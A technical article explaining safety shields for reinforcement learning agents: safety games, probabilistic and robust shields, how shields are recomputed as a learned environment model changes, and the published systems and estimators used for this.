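# Recomputing safety shields as a learned environment model changes

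## What a shield is and why it has to be recomputed

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes the current state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. Training consists of episodes, which are runs of many steps that each begin from a starting state. Over thousands of episodes the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. The agent finds out what an action does largely by trying it. A crash does no harm in a simulator, but it does with a real drone or water tank, and a penalty in the reward teaches the agent to avoid crashes only after it has had some.

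A shield is a component that gives the set of actions an agent may take in each state, called the state's permitted set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on correcting control systems while they run. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the agent's choice and replace an unsafe action with a safe one. The computation is nearly identical in both cases. A shield of this kind has to keep every run within the safety requirement, and it should block an action only if the action could endanger safety. This second quality is called permissiveness, and one shield is more permissive than another if its permitted sets contain the other's.

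A shield is computed from a description of the bad states and a model of what each action can do, without using the reward. The model is usually the weak point. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the shield's guarantee holds only relative to the model, so if the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield cannot prevent the resulting harm. A model that the agent is still learning will be wrong or imprecise in places, so a shield computed from it goes out of date as the agent collects more data.

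### The safety game and its winning region

The strictest kind of shield comes from a safety game, which is played on a graph. In each state the agent picks an action, the environment picks one of that action's possible outcomes, and the agent must never enter a bad state. Every possible outcome counts equally, however unlikely it is. Könighofer and colleagues treat outcomes this way because there may be too little data to put probabilities on them, or because the environment may contain a real opponent. In one of their demonstrations, the agent flies a delivery drone and the model treats a second drone as if it were trying to collide with it. The shielded agent never violated safety during training, and it reached a good policy in a fraction of the time that an unshielded agent needed.

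The winning region W is the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whichever possible outcomes occur. Post(s, a) is the set of possible outcomes of action a in state s.

1. Start with W₀, all states that are not bad.
2. Given Wᵢ, delete every state in which each action has at least one possible outcome outside Wᵢ. The remaining states form Wᵢ₊₁.
3. Stop when a round deletes nothing. The set at that point is W.

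Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so the procedure ends on a finite graph. If a state is deleted in round i, the environment can force a bad state from there within i steps. Every surviving state has an action whose outcomes all lie in W, so the agent can stay in W forever. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same computation as growing a set of dangerous states backwards from the bad ones, and note that it takes time linear in the size of the graph.

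In a state s of W, the shield permits an action a exactly when Post(s, a) lies entirely inside W. This can block an action long before anything goes wrong. In the main example of Alshiekh and colleagues, a 100-litre tank gains one to two litres a second while its valve is open and loses between zero and one litre a second. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The states of the game therefore include the time since the valve last moved. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow with no outflow add six litres, enough to fill the tank from 94.

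A smaller example has three platforms in a row, 0, 1 and 2, and one bad state, "fall". The agent can move between adjacent platforms, and it can stay on 0 or 2 but not on 1. In version 1 of the example, every move succeeds. The computation starts from {0, 1, 2} and stops at once, because each platform has an action that keeps the agent in the set. W is therefore {0, 1, 2}, and the shield permits every action.

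### What a change in the model does to the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way blocks no more than it has to. For any action it blocks, there is an environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which taking that action brings a nonzero probability of a violation no matter what the agent does afterwards. They construct this environment by making all the outcomes that the model allows equally likely. So nobody can loosen such a shield and keep its guarantee without first improving the model.

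A model that omits a real possibility is the more dangerous case. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the agent. Such behaviour moves the game into a single state from which the agent always wins, and the shield permits every action from then on. One behaviour outside the model therefore removes the protection until someone computes a new shield.

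In version 2 of the platform example, staying on 2 may cause a fall. The agent can still move safely back to 1, so no platform drops out of W and the agent loses only the option of staying on 2. In version 3, moving back from 2 may also cause a fall. Both actions on 2 can now lead outside the set, so the first round deletes platform 2. The second round checks 0 and 1 against the smaller set {0, 1}. The agent can stay on 0 or move from 1 to 0, so both platforms remain and W is {0, 1}.

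| Version | Outcomes of staying on 2 | Outcomes of moving back from 2 | W | Permitted on 1 | Permitted on 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | {0, 1, 2} | move to 0, move to 2 | stay, move back |
| 2 | 2 or fall | 1 | {0, 1, 2} | move to 0, move to 2 | move back |
| 3 | 2 or fall | 1 or fall | {0, 1} | move to 0 | nothing |
| 4 | 2 or fall | 1 | {0, 1, 2} | move to 0, move to 2 | move back |

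Version 3 has two effects beyond the action that changed. The shield now blocks the move from 1 to 2, even though that move still lands on 2 every time. Also, an agent on 2 when the new shield takes effect is outside W. Although it got there by permitted actions, it now has no permitted actions under the rule for permitted sets.

Adding an outcome to Post(s, a) can never add a state to W or an action to a permitted set, because any state that the old computation deleted still fails the test. Removing an outcome can restore states and actions but never remove them. Version 4 rules out the fall when moving back from 2, so platform 2 passes the test again and W returns to {0, 1, 2}. The same reasoning applies to the water tank. If someone measured an inflow of three litres a second, three seconds could add nine litres, and the ban on opening the valve would have to begin above 90.

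One observed fall is enough to add an outcome to the model, but no number of uneventful moves is enough, by itself, to remove one, because the outcome might just be rare. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) make this point about statistical estimates of transitions in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They mention a common way around it, which is to assume that every real outcome has at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 5% and the data show with high confidence that the known outcomes have a total probability above 95%, any other outcome can be ruled out with the same confidence. The alternative is to know the graph of possible transitions in advance.

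Under either assumption, a fall that really happened stays in the model. Version 4 therefore makes sense only if the fall in version 3 came from a cautious guess or a mistake. Such mistakes occur in learned models. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that builds its model by merging situations in the agent's history that look alike. With little data, it can merge two different situations, and a danger in one then makes a harmless action in the other look unsafe. Once it has more data, it separates them and the action becomes available again. To limit such errors, the system merges two situations only when a long enough stretch of shared behaviour supports the merge.

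Waga and colleagues also had to decide how the model should treat actions that the agent has never tried. The standard construction blocks them, since no known transition keeps the play in a safe state. Waga and colleagues instead send every untried action to an extra state that counts as safe, because there is no evidence that the action is unsafe. The agent's first attempts are therefore unprotected. Their theorem guarantees safety once the learned model covers everything the real system can do, which it does not early in training.

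### Shields that allow some risk

The safety game is often too strict. If a sensor can fail at any moment and the failure can cause a crash, the environment can always choose the failure, so W may be empty. The usual remedy is to restore the probabilities by using a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a starting state, and taking action a in state s leads to each next state s′ with a fixed probability T(s, a, s′). For each s and a, these probabilities add up to one. Keeping only the transitions with probability above zero, and ignoring their probabilities, gives back the graph of a safety game.

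A probabilistic shield has two settings: a lookahead h, the number of future steps over which it measures risk, and a threshold θ, the risk it tolerates. In the form used by Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it permits an action if the best achievable probability of staying safe over the lookahead is at least 1 − θ. "Best achievable" means that the agent takes the action now and then does whatever is safest. The calculation works backwards from the horizon:

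- V₀(s) = 1 for every state that is not bad, and Vₖ(s) = 0 for every bad state and every k.
- Qₖ(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · Vₖ₋₁(s′), summing over the next states s′.
- Vₖ(s) is the largest Qₖ(s, a) over all actions a, for every state that is not bad.

The shield permits action a in state s when Qₕ(s, a) ≥ 1 − θ. If θ = 0 and the lookahead is at least as long as the number of states, the shield permits the same actions in W as the safety game does.

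Suppose that in version 3 of the platforms, staying on 2 ends in a fall with probability 0.2, moving back from 2 ends in a fall with probability 0.04, and θ is 0.05. For any lookahead of two steps or more, moving back from 2 has the value 0.96, since platforms 1 and 0 are safe. Staying has a value of at most 0.8 × 0.96, about 0.77, and moving from 1 to 2 has the value 0.96. So the agent may now visit platform 2, which the game forbids, but must leave it at once. If the estimated risk of moving back rises to 0.08, the value drops to 0.92. The shield then blocks the move from 1 to 2, and on platform 2 no action reaches 0.95, so a fallback rule has to decide what the agent may do. A change in one number has brought back the situation of version 3, with the graph unchanged.

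The lookahead matters as much as the threshold. With a lookahead of one step, moving from 1 to 2 looks completely safe, because the fall can only happen on the following step. Brorholt and colleagues built an environment to test this weakness, in which the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small danger at each of 100 steps. With lookaheads of 75 steps or fewer, the trained policies ended in an unsafe state in 40.1% of episodes, compared with none at 100 steps.

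Even a long lookahead does not bound the total risk of an episode, because the shield ignores risks the agent has already taken. On the platforms, it permits the trip from 1 to 2 and back each time at a 4% risk, so after 25 trips the chance of at least one fall is about 64%. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this and accept it because a shield that counts past risks is hard to compute and conservative. Such a shield blocks actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use a shield that carries a violation budget from step to step. It permits only choices whose worst-case expected budget at the next step does not exceed the remaining budget, which bounds the probability of a violation over the whole run.

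An older rule, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), compares the actions in a state with one another. It computes for each action the smallest probability of ever reaching a bad state afterwards, and permits the action if that probability, multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1, is no greater than the probability for the safest action. The safest action always passes, so the permitted set is never empty. But on platform 1, where moving to 0 carries no risk, any δ above zero blocks the move to 2, however small its risk. Lowering the estimated risk of one action can also block another. On platform 2, staying has a risk of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.232 and passes with δ = 0.15. If the estimated risk of moving back falls from 0.04 to 0.02, staying no longer passes, although its own risk has also fallen slightly.

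All these calculations treat the probabilities as known. In an interval MDP, each transition probability is known only to lie between a lower and an upper bound, as is usual for estimates from data. A robust shield uses the worst probabilities that the intervals allow, and an optimistic shield uses the best. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe the robust case as another game, in which the agent picks actions and an adversary picks probabilities from the allowed sets. Suppose the data so far put the risk of moving back from platform 2 between 0.01 and 0.12, and staying there is riskier at every value in that interval. With θ = 0.05, the robust shield gives the move from 1 to 2 a value of 0.88 and blocks it, while the optimistic shield gives it 0.99 and permits it. If later data narrow the interval to between 0.02 and 0.045, the robust value rises to 0.955 and both shields permit the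 move.

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the graph is known, so each possible outcome gets an interval that excludes zero. W therefore never changes, and recomputation updates the shield as the intervals change. Their first shield comes from a model built without data, so in the robust form nearly every action seems unsafe and the shield mostly uses its fallback rule. The first recomputation, after 1,000 episodes, typically gives a very different shield. In three of the five test environments, the agent's reward then dropped for a while because its policy suited the old permitted sets and no longer fitted the new ones.

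A shield can be computed just once if the data are gathered first. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this by sampling every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times in a simulator, building an interval model, and training the agent under a fixed shield. In their tests these shields met the required safety level, while shields built from single best estimates often missed it when samples were few or moderate. The safety figures are rough because they rest on 15 evaluation episodes for each configuration and three random seeds. The method requires a simulator that can start from any state. Brorholt and colleagues study the case where there is no such simulator and the agent gathers the data by acting. A separate data collection phase would then leave the agent unprotected when the least is known, so the shield has to be in place from the start and change as the model does.

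## How published systems combine exploration, model learning and shield updates

An agent that learns its model while acting gathers data only on the actions it takes, so when the shield blocks an action, the agent cannot collect the evidence that could show the action to be harmless. Four published systems handle this problem differently, partly because they start from different knowledge of the environment. Three date from 2021 and 2022, and the fourth, by Brorholt and colleagues, dates from August 2026.

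### Traffic lights with re-estimated probabilities

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues, 2021) applied a changing shield to traffic lights. Deixelberger's master's thesis, *Benchmarking for Adaptive Shielding* (2021), describes the software behind it. The shield guards against poor performance, such as traffic jams, rather than against bad states. At each step it either passes on the traffic-light controller's command or replaces it. Each replacement is penalized, so the shield should step in only when the gain in traffic flow outweighs the penalty. To find the best balance, the system builds an MDP whose actions stand for changes to the controller's command, then looks for the choices with the best long-run average, counting both traffic performance and interference.

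The MDP describes the traffic and the controller together. If the controller is a learning agent, each change in its policy changes the probabilities in the shield's model, even when the drivers behave as before. In the previous section's MDPs, the probabilities describe only the environment, so a new policy doesn't change them.

In the generic version of the shield, the initial model assigns equal probability to every change in traffic, so the same starting shield can be used in many different road networks. While the lights run, a monitor records what the traffic and the controller do, and the system re-estimates the probabilities from these records. At fixed intervals, the system compares the current model with the observations and computes a new shield if the gap exceeds a threshold. The full model may have infinitely many states, so the system computes the shield on a finite simplification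 and refines its states when they are too coarse.

Deixelberger ran the system in SUMO, a traffic simulator, and computed the shields with Storm, a program for analysing MDPs. The tests varied the traffic density at a single crossing and across a road network, and another test gave priority to public transport. The motivating case is a highway accident that pushes traffic onto smaller roads. An unshielded controller lets a jam form there, while the adaptive shield keeps the traffic moving. Because a jam does no lasting harm, this system can learn about bad outcomes by letting them happen, so the experiments are weak evidence about shields meant to prevent crashes. Still, this is the only one of the four systems designed for a changing environment. The other three assume that the environment is fixed and that only their knowledge of it improves.

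### A deterministic automaton learned from histories

Waga and colleagues aim to shield an agent without prior knowledge of the system, starting from a safety requirement and what the agent can observe. The model they learn is a Mealy machine, a finite-state machine that reads one input at a time, moves to a new state and produces an output. Each input pairs the agent's action with the environment's move. In their version of the water tank, the environment's move is the amount of water that flows in and out, and the output is "low", "safe" or "high".

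The machine is deterministic, so the same sequence of inputs always gives the same output. Only the environment's moves are random, and the machine does not record how often each one occurs. With the valve open, the simulated inflow is one or two litres with equal probability, but the learned model records only that both are possible. The shield is then computed from a safety game, where these frequencies would make no difference.

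The learning algorithm is a variant of RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an older method for learning automata from examples. It works in these steps:

1. Store every history of inputs so far, together with the output that followed it.
2. Build a tree with a separate state for each history.
3. Merge states whose futures look alike, as long as the result still agrees with all the data.
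4. Combine the merged machine with the safety requirement into a safety game, and compute the winning region and the permitted sets.

The merging in step 3 lets the shield block an action after a history in which it has not yet caused an accident. Suppose that platform 2 in the earlier example collapses whenever the agent stays on it, and that the learner has no information about platforms. The agent moves right twice, stays, and falls. In a later episode it moves right, right, left and right, which also takes it to platform 2. In the unmerged tree this is a new history, so the shield has no reason to block staying. If the learner has merged the two histories, the shield blocks it.

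A wrong merge can also be hard to correct. Suppose the learner merges platform 0 with platform 2 before the agent has ever stayed on 0. The shield then blocks staying on 0 as well, so an agent that keeps to its permitted sets cannot make the observation that would most directly refute the merge. The learner has to discover the mistake through some other action that works differently on the two platforms.

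The experiments compared this shield with an unshielded agent and with safe padding, an earlier technique that also learns a model during training. Safe padding blocks actions that bring the agent too close to a place where something might go wrong. It treats each observation as a separate state, so it does not apply what it learns in one situation to another. Waga and colleagues report that their shield significantly reduced the number of undesired events during training, that the trained controller was often better, and that the extra computing time was acceptable. Some accidents remain likely, because the shield permits an untried action unless the learner has merged the situation with an earlier one where that action proved dangerous.

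### MDPs learned from traces

If an agent can slip on ice and the learner cannot observe each slip as a move of the environment, the same actions sometimes end on solid ground and sometimes in a hole, so no deterministic machine fits the data. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) therefore learns MDPs. The designers need an observation function that maps each real state to the properties that matter for safety, but they do not need to know the MDP's graph or probabilities.

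The agent explores and collects traces of its actions and observations. An algorithm called IOAlergia learns an MDP from these traces, and the system computes a shield from the MDP. The agent then explores further under this shield, and the added traces give a better MDP and a better shield in the next round. IOAlergia also starts from a tree of histories, but it counts how often each observation followed each action. It merges two states when the difference between their frequencies is small enough to be due to chance.

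How small the difference must be depends on the amount of data. A standard form of the test compares the difference with (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/α)), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of observations and α sets how strict the test is. With α = 0.05 and 20 observations on each side, the limit is about 0.61, so a tile where the agent slips 10% of the time can share a state with one where it slips 60% of the time. The model then gives both tiles a risk somewhere in between. With 2,000 observations on each side, the limit falls to 0.06 and the learner keeps the two tiles apart. A shield computed from an early model, when there are few observations, can therefore be too strict on the safer tile and too lax on the more slippery one.

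The shield in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* compares each action with the safest one in the same state, as in the rule of Jansen and colleagues. During training it treats unknown actions as harmless, as Waga and colleagues do, but the final shield treats them as violations. This change makes sense because the agent needs to explore only while it is collecting data.

The agent explores only inside the shield, but the shield allows unknown actions, so the agent can try each of them at least once. If an action that is usually safe ends in a hole the first time, its estimated risk is 100%, and the shield may block it from then on. The agent then gathers no more data on that action in that state. The estimate can fall only if the learner merges the state with a similar one where the action has had better outcomes.

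The experiments used slippery gridworlds, maps of square tiles, some of them dangerous. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table estimating the long-term reward for every action in every state. As the agent explored more, the learned models improved and the resulting shields prevented many safety violations.

### The training loop of Brorholt and colleagues

Brorholt and colleagues assume more than the two automata-learning systems do, because they take the graph as known and learn only the probabilities. They want a final policy that meets the safety threshold and earns a high reward, with few accidents during training. These aims conflict, because an agent that avoids accidents also avoids places where it could learn about better or safer routes.

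Their Algorithm 1 interleaves the training of the policy, the estimation of the model and the computation of the shield:

1. Start with an empty Q-table and a count of zero for every transition.
2. At the start of episode 0, and again after every u episodes, estimate the model from the counts and compute a new shield from the estimate.
3. At each step, with probability ε, pick an action at random from all the actions, including those the shield blocks.
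4. Otherwise, pick the permitted action with the highest value in the Q-table.
5. Take the action, update the Q-table with the reward, and add one to the count for the transition that occurred.
6. After the last episode, return the policy, the shield and the model.

The default ε is 0.05, so about one step in 20 is random. The default shield is robust, with an update delay u of 1,000 episodes, a lookahead of 100 steps and a threshold θ of 0.05. The parameter κ controls the fallback rule for states where no action meets the threshold. Estimating the model and updating the shield take the most computation in the loop. No single update delay between 250 and 2,000 episodes was best in all the tests.

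The counts in step 5 include every action the agent takes, random or not. Unlike in the traffic-light model, they also remain valid as the agent's policy changes, because the probability of slipping after an action does not depend on why the agent chose it.

| System | Known at the start | What it learns | Actions without data | New shield | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pranger and colleagues | A first abstract model of traffic and controller | Probabilities, and extra states where needed | Start from assumed probabilities | At fixed intervals, if model and observations differ enough | Simulated road traffic |
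| Waga and colleagues | Safety requirement, observable inputs and outputs | A deterministic automaton | Permitted, unless a merge links them to a known danger | Regularly during training | Simulated control tasks |
| *Automata Learning meets Shielding* | Safety requirement, observation function | An MDP, including its states | Permitted in training, blocked in the final shield | After each round of exploration | Slippery gridworlds |
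| Brorholt and colleagues | The complete graph | Probabilities, mostly as intervals | Mostly blocked by a robust shield, permitted by an optimistic one | Every u episodes | Five MDPs with 202 to 2,000 states |

These experiments do not show which system is best, because the test environments differ and Brorholt and colleagues did not run any of the earlier systems for comparison. The systems also solve different problems. The 2026 method as it stands requires the designer to draw the graph of possible transitions, whereas systems that learn the graph from traces are for designers who cannot draw it.

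### Safety and reward in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues took one environment from earlier work and built the other four themselves.

| Environment | States | Task | Source of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a vertical distance from a passing plane | The other plane changes altitude at random, and the agent's own plane sometimes ignores a command |
| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a predator to a goal | The agent may slip towards the predator, more often when it is close |
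| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach one of several goals with different rewards | The agent may slip in a random direction, near holes |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose one of two roads and follow it for 100 steps | The more rewarding road can end in an unsafe state |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well | The well may pull the agent in, more often when it is close |

They tested 21 configurations and repeated each run 100 times. One baseline was an unshielded agent that received a penalty for each safety violation. The other, which they call the oracle, used a shield computed in the same way from the true probabilities. The oracle is not available in practice, but comparing against it shows how much is lost by not knowing those probabilities. For the final policies, they measured the reward over 1,000 episodes and calculated the exact probability of an unsafe episode with PRISM, another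 program for analysing MDPs.

In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many safety violations during training as the oracle did. The unshielded agent was generally less safe, and by a very large margin in gravity and crossroads, where its final policy ended in an unsafe state in 99.2% and 40.1% of episodes, respectively. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the frequent positive rewards outweighed the strong penalty. Q-learning also discounts the future, which probably made things worse. With their discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away counts for only about half a percent of its size.

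In the gravity results, not knowing the probabilities reduced reward. The unshielded agent earned a reward of 30.35 but almost always crashed. The oracle earned 19.86 with 4.5% of episodes unsafe, and the default adaptive shield earned 8.27 with about 4% unsafe. The adaptive shield therefore earned less than half the oracle's reward and was hardly any safer. A robust shield also blocks some actions whose true risk is acceptable.

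Before its first update, the robust shield relied mainly on its fallback rule, so the threshold θ had little effect. After one or two updates, the threshold decided most steps in antlion, sinkholes, crossroads and gravity. In aircraft, the shield used the fallback rule for much longer because the agent needed more data to learn how the other plane moves. The threshold therefore had little effect there, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes although θ was 5%.

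The model estimate also improved most at the first update. Brorholt and colleagues measured the average distance between the true and estimated probabilities over all uncertain transitions. After the first update this average barely changed, although the estimates for transitions on the agent's usual routes kept improving. The average includes many transitions that the agent hardly ever takes. Estimating all of them precisely would require the agent to visit dangerous places repeatedly, and a good policy does not need that precision.

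### Comparing the estimators

The default estimator, linearly updating intervals (LUI), starts with a prior interval for every probability and adjusts both ends as counts come in. The PAC (probably approximately correct) estimator builds intervals that simultaneously contain all the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, here 90%. Brorholt and colleagues tested both estimators with robust and optimistic shields. They also tested a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimator, which gives one best guess for each probability and no interval. All three converge to the true probabilities if the agent keeps trying every transition, but only PAC gives a statistical guarantee after a finite amount of data.

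PAC is slow because its guarantee allows a 10% chance of error across all uncertain transitions together, so each interval gets a tiny share of that 10% and has to be wide. In some environments the robust PAC shield never obtained precise enough estimates, and the fallback rule remained in use. The MAP shield did badly in antlion because the agent almost never left the area around its starting point. With the interval estimators, the agent reached the goal along a few narrow paths. The unshielded and oracle agents moved more freely.

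Contrary to what one would expect, a robust shield did not always give safer policies than an optimistic one. In aircraft, the default robust shield had 8.3% unsafe episodes, and at least one less cautious estimator reduced this to 5.2%. Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the agent discovers things. Suppose that one route has a true risk of 4%, and that after thousands of visits the upper bound of its interval is 4.5%. Another route has a true risk of 1%, but after ten visits its upper bound is still 30%. A robust shield with θ = 0.05 permits the 4% route and blocks the 1% route, so the agent keeps using the worse route and the interval for the better one stays wide. An optimistic shield permits both routes until the data indicate that one is too risky.

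Caution about the model is different from caution about the environment. Early in training, an optimistic shield permits nearly everything, including actions that later turn out to be dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually raising the safety threshold, but their experiments used only constant thresholds.

### How the lookahead changes the results

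The default lookahead of 100 steps happens to match the length of the roads in crossroads. Brorholt and colleagues also tried lookaheads from 6 to 200 steps, and the two environments most affected had opposite problems.

| Lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
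| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 150 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 3.81 | 2.5% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At every lookahead up to 75 steps, the crossroads agent had exactly the same reward and risk as an agent with no shield. The shield was running but never changed the agent's choice of road. Most of the danger on the risky road must lie towards the end of its 100 steps. If it were spread evenly, a total risk of 40.1% would mean about 0.5% a step, and a lookahead of 12 steps would already show a risk of 6%, above the threshold. By the time a short lookahead reaches the danger, the agent can no longer choose another road.

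In gravity, a longer lookahead made the agent steadily safer but took away nearly all its reward. The threshold θ stayed at 5% for every lookahead, which allows a constant risk of about 0.85% per step over six steps, but only about 0.026% per step over 200 steps. Lengthening the lookahead without raising θ therefore also makes the shield stricter. A designer could separate the two effects by raising θ along with the lookahead, but the experiments did not do this.

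Changing the lookahead had little effect in the other environments. Aircraft episodes end after 20 steps, so a lookahead beyond that adds nothing. In antlion and sinkholes, the share of unsafe episodes stayed between 3% and 5% at every lookahead, with no clear trend. A long lookahead is needed where an early choice commits the agent to a danger that comes late, and a designer has to know or suspect that such choices exist before setting the lookahead.

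### Exploring outside the shield

Brorholt and colleagues observed that in practice the shield can fail to approach the ideal one, even with long training. A robust shield blocks actions it has too little data on as well as actions known to be risky. If the agent never takes blocked actions, those blocked for lack of data stay blocked, even if they are safe. This is why the random actions in step 3 of the algorithm are chosen from all actions, including blocked ones.

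A comparison version also drew random actions from the permitted set. Once its shield had found an acceptable route, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new. In some environments this did not noticeably reduce the reward, because the first route was good enough, but in antlion and gravity the agent missed better routes.

The random actions supply data slowly. In a state with four actions, a random step picks a particular one a quarter of the time, so the agent takes a given blocked action in about 1.25% of its visits, or 12 or 13 times in a thousand. If a better route starts with two blocked actions in a row, the agent takes both in only about one attempt in 6,400. The paper proposes steering the random choices towards states and actions with little data, which would collect this data faster, but leaves that to future work.

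Ignoring the shield also weakens the safety guarantee during training, because a safety-game shield guarantees safety only while the agent takes permitted actions. In version 2 of the platform example, staying on platform 2 may cause a fall, so the shield blocks it. An agent that ignores the shield when exploring with ε = 0.05 still stays there in 2.5% of its steps on that platform. If staying leads to a fall one time in five, the chance of at least one fall over 100 steps on that platform is about 39%, compared with zero without the random steps.

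With a probabilistic shield the loss can look smaller, but it depends on how risky the blocked action is. If moving back from platform 2 carries a 4% risk and staying carries 20%, the random steps raise the immediate risk on that platform from 4% to 4.4%. A random step is as likely to pick an action that is certain to end in a crash as one with a risk just above the threshold θ, so θ does not limit the risk of a random step. Brorholt and colleagues do not claim that training itself is safe. They say that some violations may be unavoidable and aim to keep the number low.

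Once the random steps are turned off after training, the agent takes only permitted actions, as the shield's risk estimate requires. The estimate then holds to the extent that the shield's intervals contain the true probabilities. The PAC estimator comes with a stated confidence that they do, while the default LUI estimator does not. However, the robust PAC shield failed more often than the other shields to get estimates precise enough to use its threshold.

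## Estimating the model and predicting how permitted actions will change

Every recomputation of a shield starts from counts. Let N be the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, and let k be the number of those times it landed in a particular next state s′. An estimator uses N and k to produce either a single probability for that transition or an interval. The choice of estimator determines how soon a robust shield starts to permit more actions, and whether a later shield can block an action that an earlier one permitted.

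The raw frequency k/N is a poor estimate early on, since one fall in two attempts would give a risk of 50%. The smoothed point estimate, which is the MAP estimator in the tests of Brorholt and colleagues, is steadier:

(k + w − 1) / (N + m(w − 1))

Here m is the number of possible next states, and w is a weight that the designer sets in advance. The formula adds w − 1 imaginary observations of each outcome to the agent's counts, so w = 1 gives the raw frequency. Brorholt and colleagues use w = 10. On platform 2, moving back has two outcomes, so the estimated risk of a fall starts at one half. If the agent then moves back 100 times and falls four times, the estimate is 13/118, or 0.11, nearly three times the observed frequency. If it keeps falling 4% of the time, the estimate drops to a 5% threshold only after about 810 visits. Smoothing overstates the probability of rare outcomes and understates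 that of common ones, so the estimates are cautious for actions that seldom end in a crash but too low for actions that usually do. For example, an action with two outcomes that has ended in a crash nine times in ten gets an estimated risk of 0.64.

### Intervals from counts

A point estimate does not show how much data lies behind it. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound from 1963 on how far an average strays from its expected value, supplies a margin. With probability at least 1 − δ_T, the true probability lies within η of the raw frequency, where

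η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

With δ_T = 0.001, the half-width η is about 0.195 after 100 visits, 0.097 after 400 and 0.049 after 1,600, so halving it takes four times as many visits.

The error probability δ_T covers one transition, but a shield depends on all of them. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) therefore fix an error probability δ for the whole model and divide it by the number of transitions. This relies on the union bound: the chance of at least one error is no larger than the sum of the separate chances. A model with 100 uncertain transitions and δ = 0.1 gets δ_T = 0.001, as above. Because δ_T appears inside a logarithm, the division increases the half-width only moderately. With 10,000 transitions and the same δ, the half-width after 100 visits is 0.247, about a quarter more than with 100 transitions.

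Two details in the version of these formulas in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) should be checked before copying it. It divides the half-width itself by the number of transitions, which would make the intervals narrower as the model grew. It also centres the interval on a smoothed estimate with w = 10, while Hoeffding's inequality applies to the raw frequency. After 100 visits to an action with two outcomes, the two estimates can differ by up to 0.076, and an implementation has to add that difference to the half-width for the guarantee to hold exactly.

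Hoeffding's margin is the same for a risk of 50% and a risk of 0.1%, although the count of a rare event varies much less. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come from the exact distribution of the count. With an error probability τ per transition, the bounds are:

- Upper bound: Beta⁻¹(1 − τ/2; k + 1, N − k), or 1 if k = N.
- Lower bound: Beta⁻¹(τ/2; k, N − k + 1), or 0 if k = 0.

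Beta⁻¹(q; x, y) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters x and y has probability q. The upper bound is the risk at which the probability of k or fewer falls in N attempts would be τ/2. If the agent has never fallen, this bound simplifies to 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N). With τ = 0.001, it is 0.073 after 100 visits and 0.005 after 1,600, the latter about a tenth of the 0.049 from Hoeffding's inequality.

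The linearly updating intervals (LUI) of Suilen and colleagues work differently. They start from a prior interval [L, U] and a prior strength n, the number of imaginary visits behind the prior. New data change the bounds to

L′ = (nL + k) / (n + N) and U′ = (nU + k) / (n + N).

Each new bound is a weighted average of the old bound and the frequency in the new data. The strength, which sets the weight on the old bound, is itself a range, from 5 to 10 in the experiments of both Suilen and Brorholt. The rule uses the larger strength for the lower bounds unless some outcome's frequency is below its lower bound, and for the upper bounds unless some outcome's frequency is above its upper bound. In these exceptions, which Suilen and colleagues call prior-data conflicts, it uses the smaller strength so that the interval moves faster. The rule then adds N to both strengths.

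The next table gives the estimated risk of moving back from platform 2 when 4% of the moves end in a fall. The interval columns show upper bounds because a robust shield uses them. The error probability is 0.001, and the LUI column assumes one update from a prior that spans nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

| Visits | Falls | Smoothed estimate | Hoeffding | Clopper-Pearson | LUI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
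| 100 | 4 | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.148 | 0.127 |
| 400 | 16 | 0.060 | 0.137 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 1,600 | 64 | 0.045 | 0.089 | 0.059 | 0.046 |

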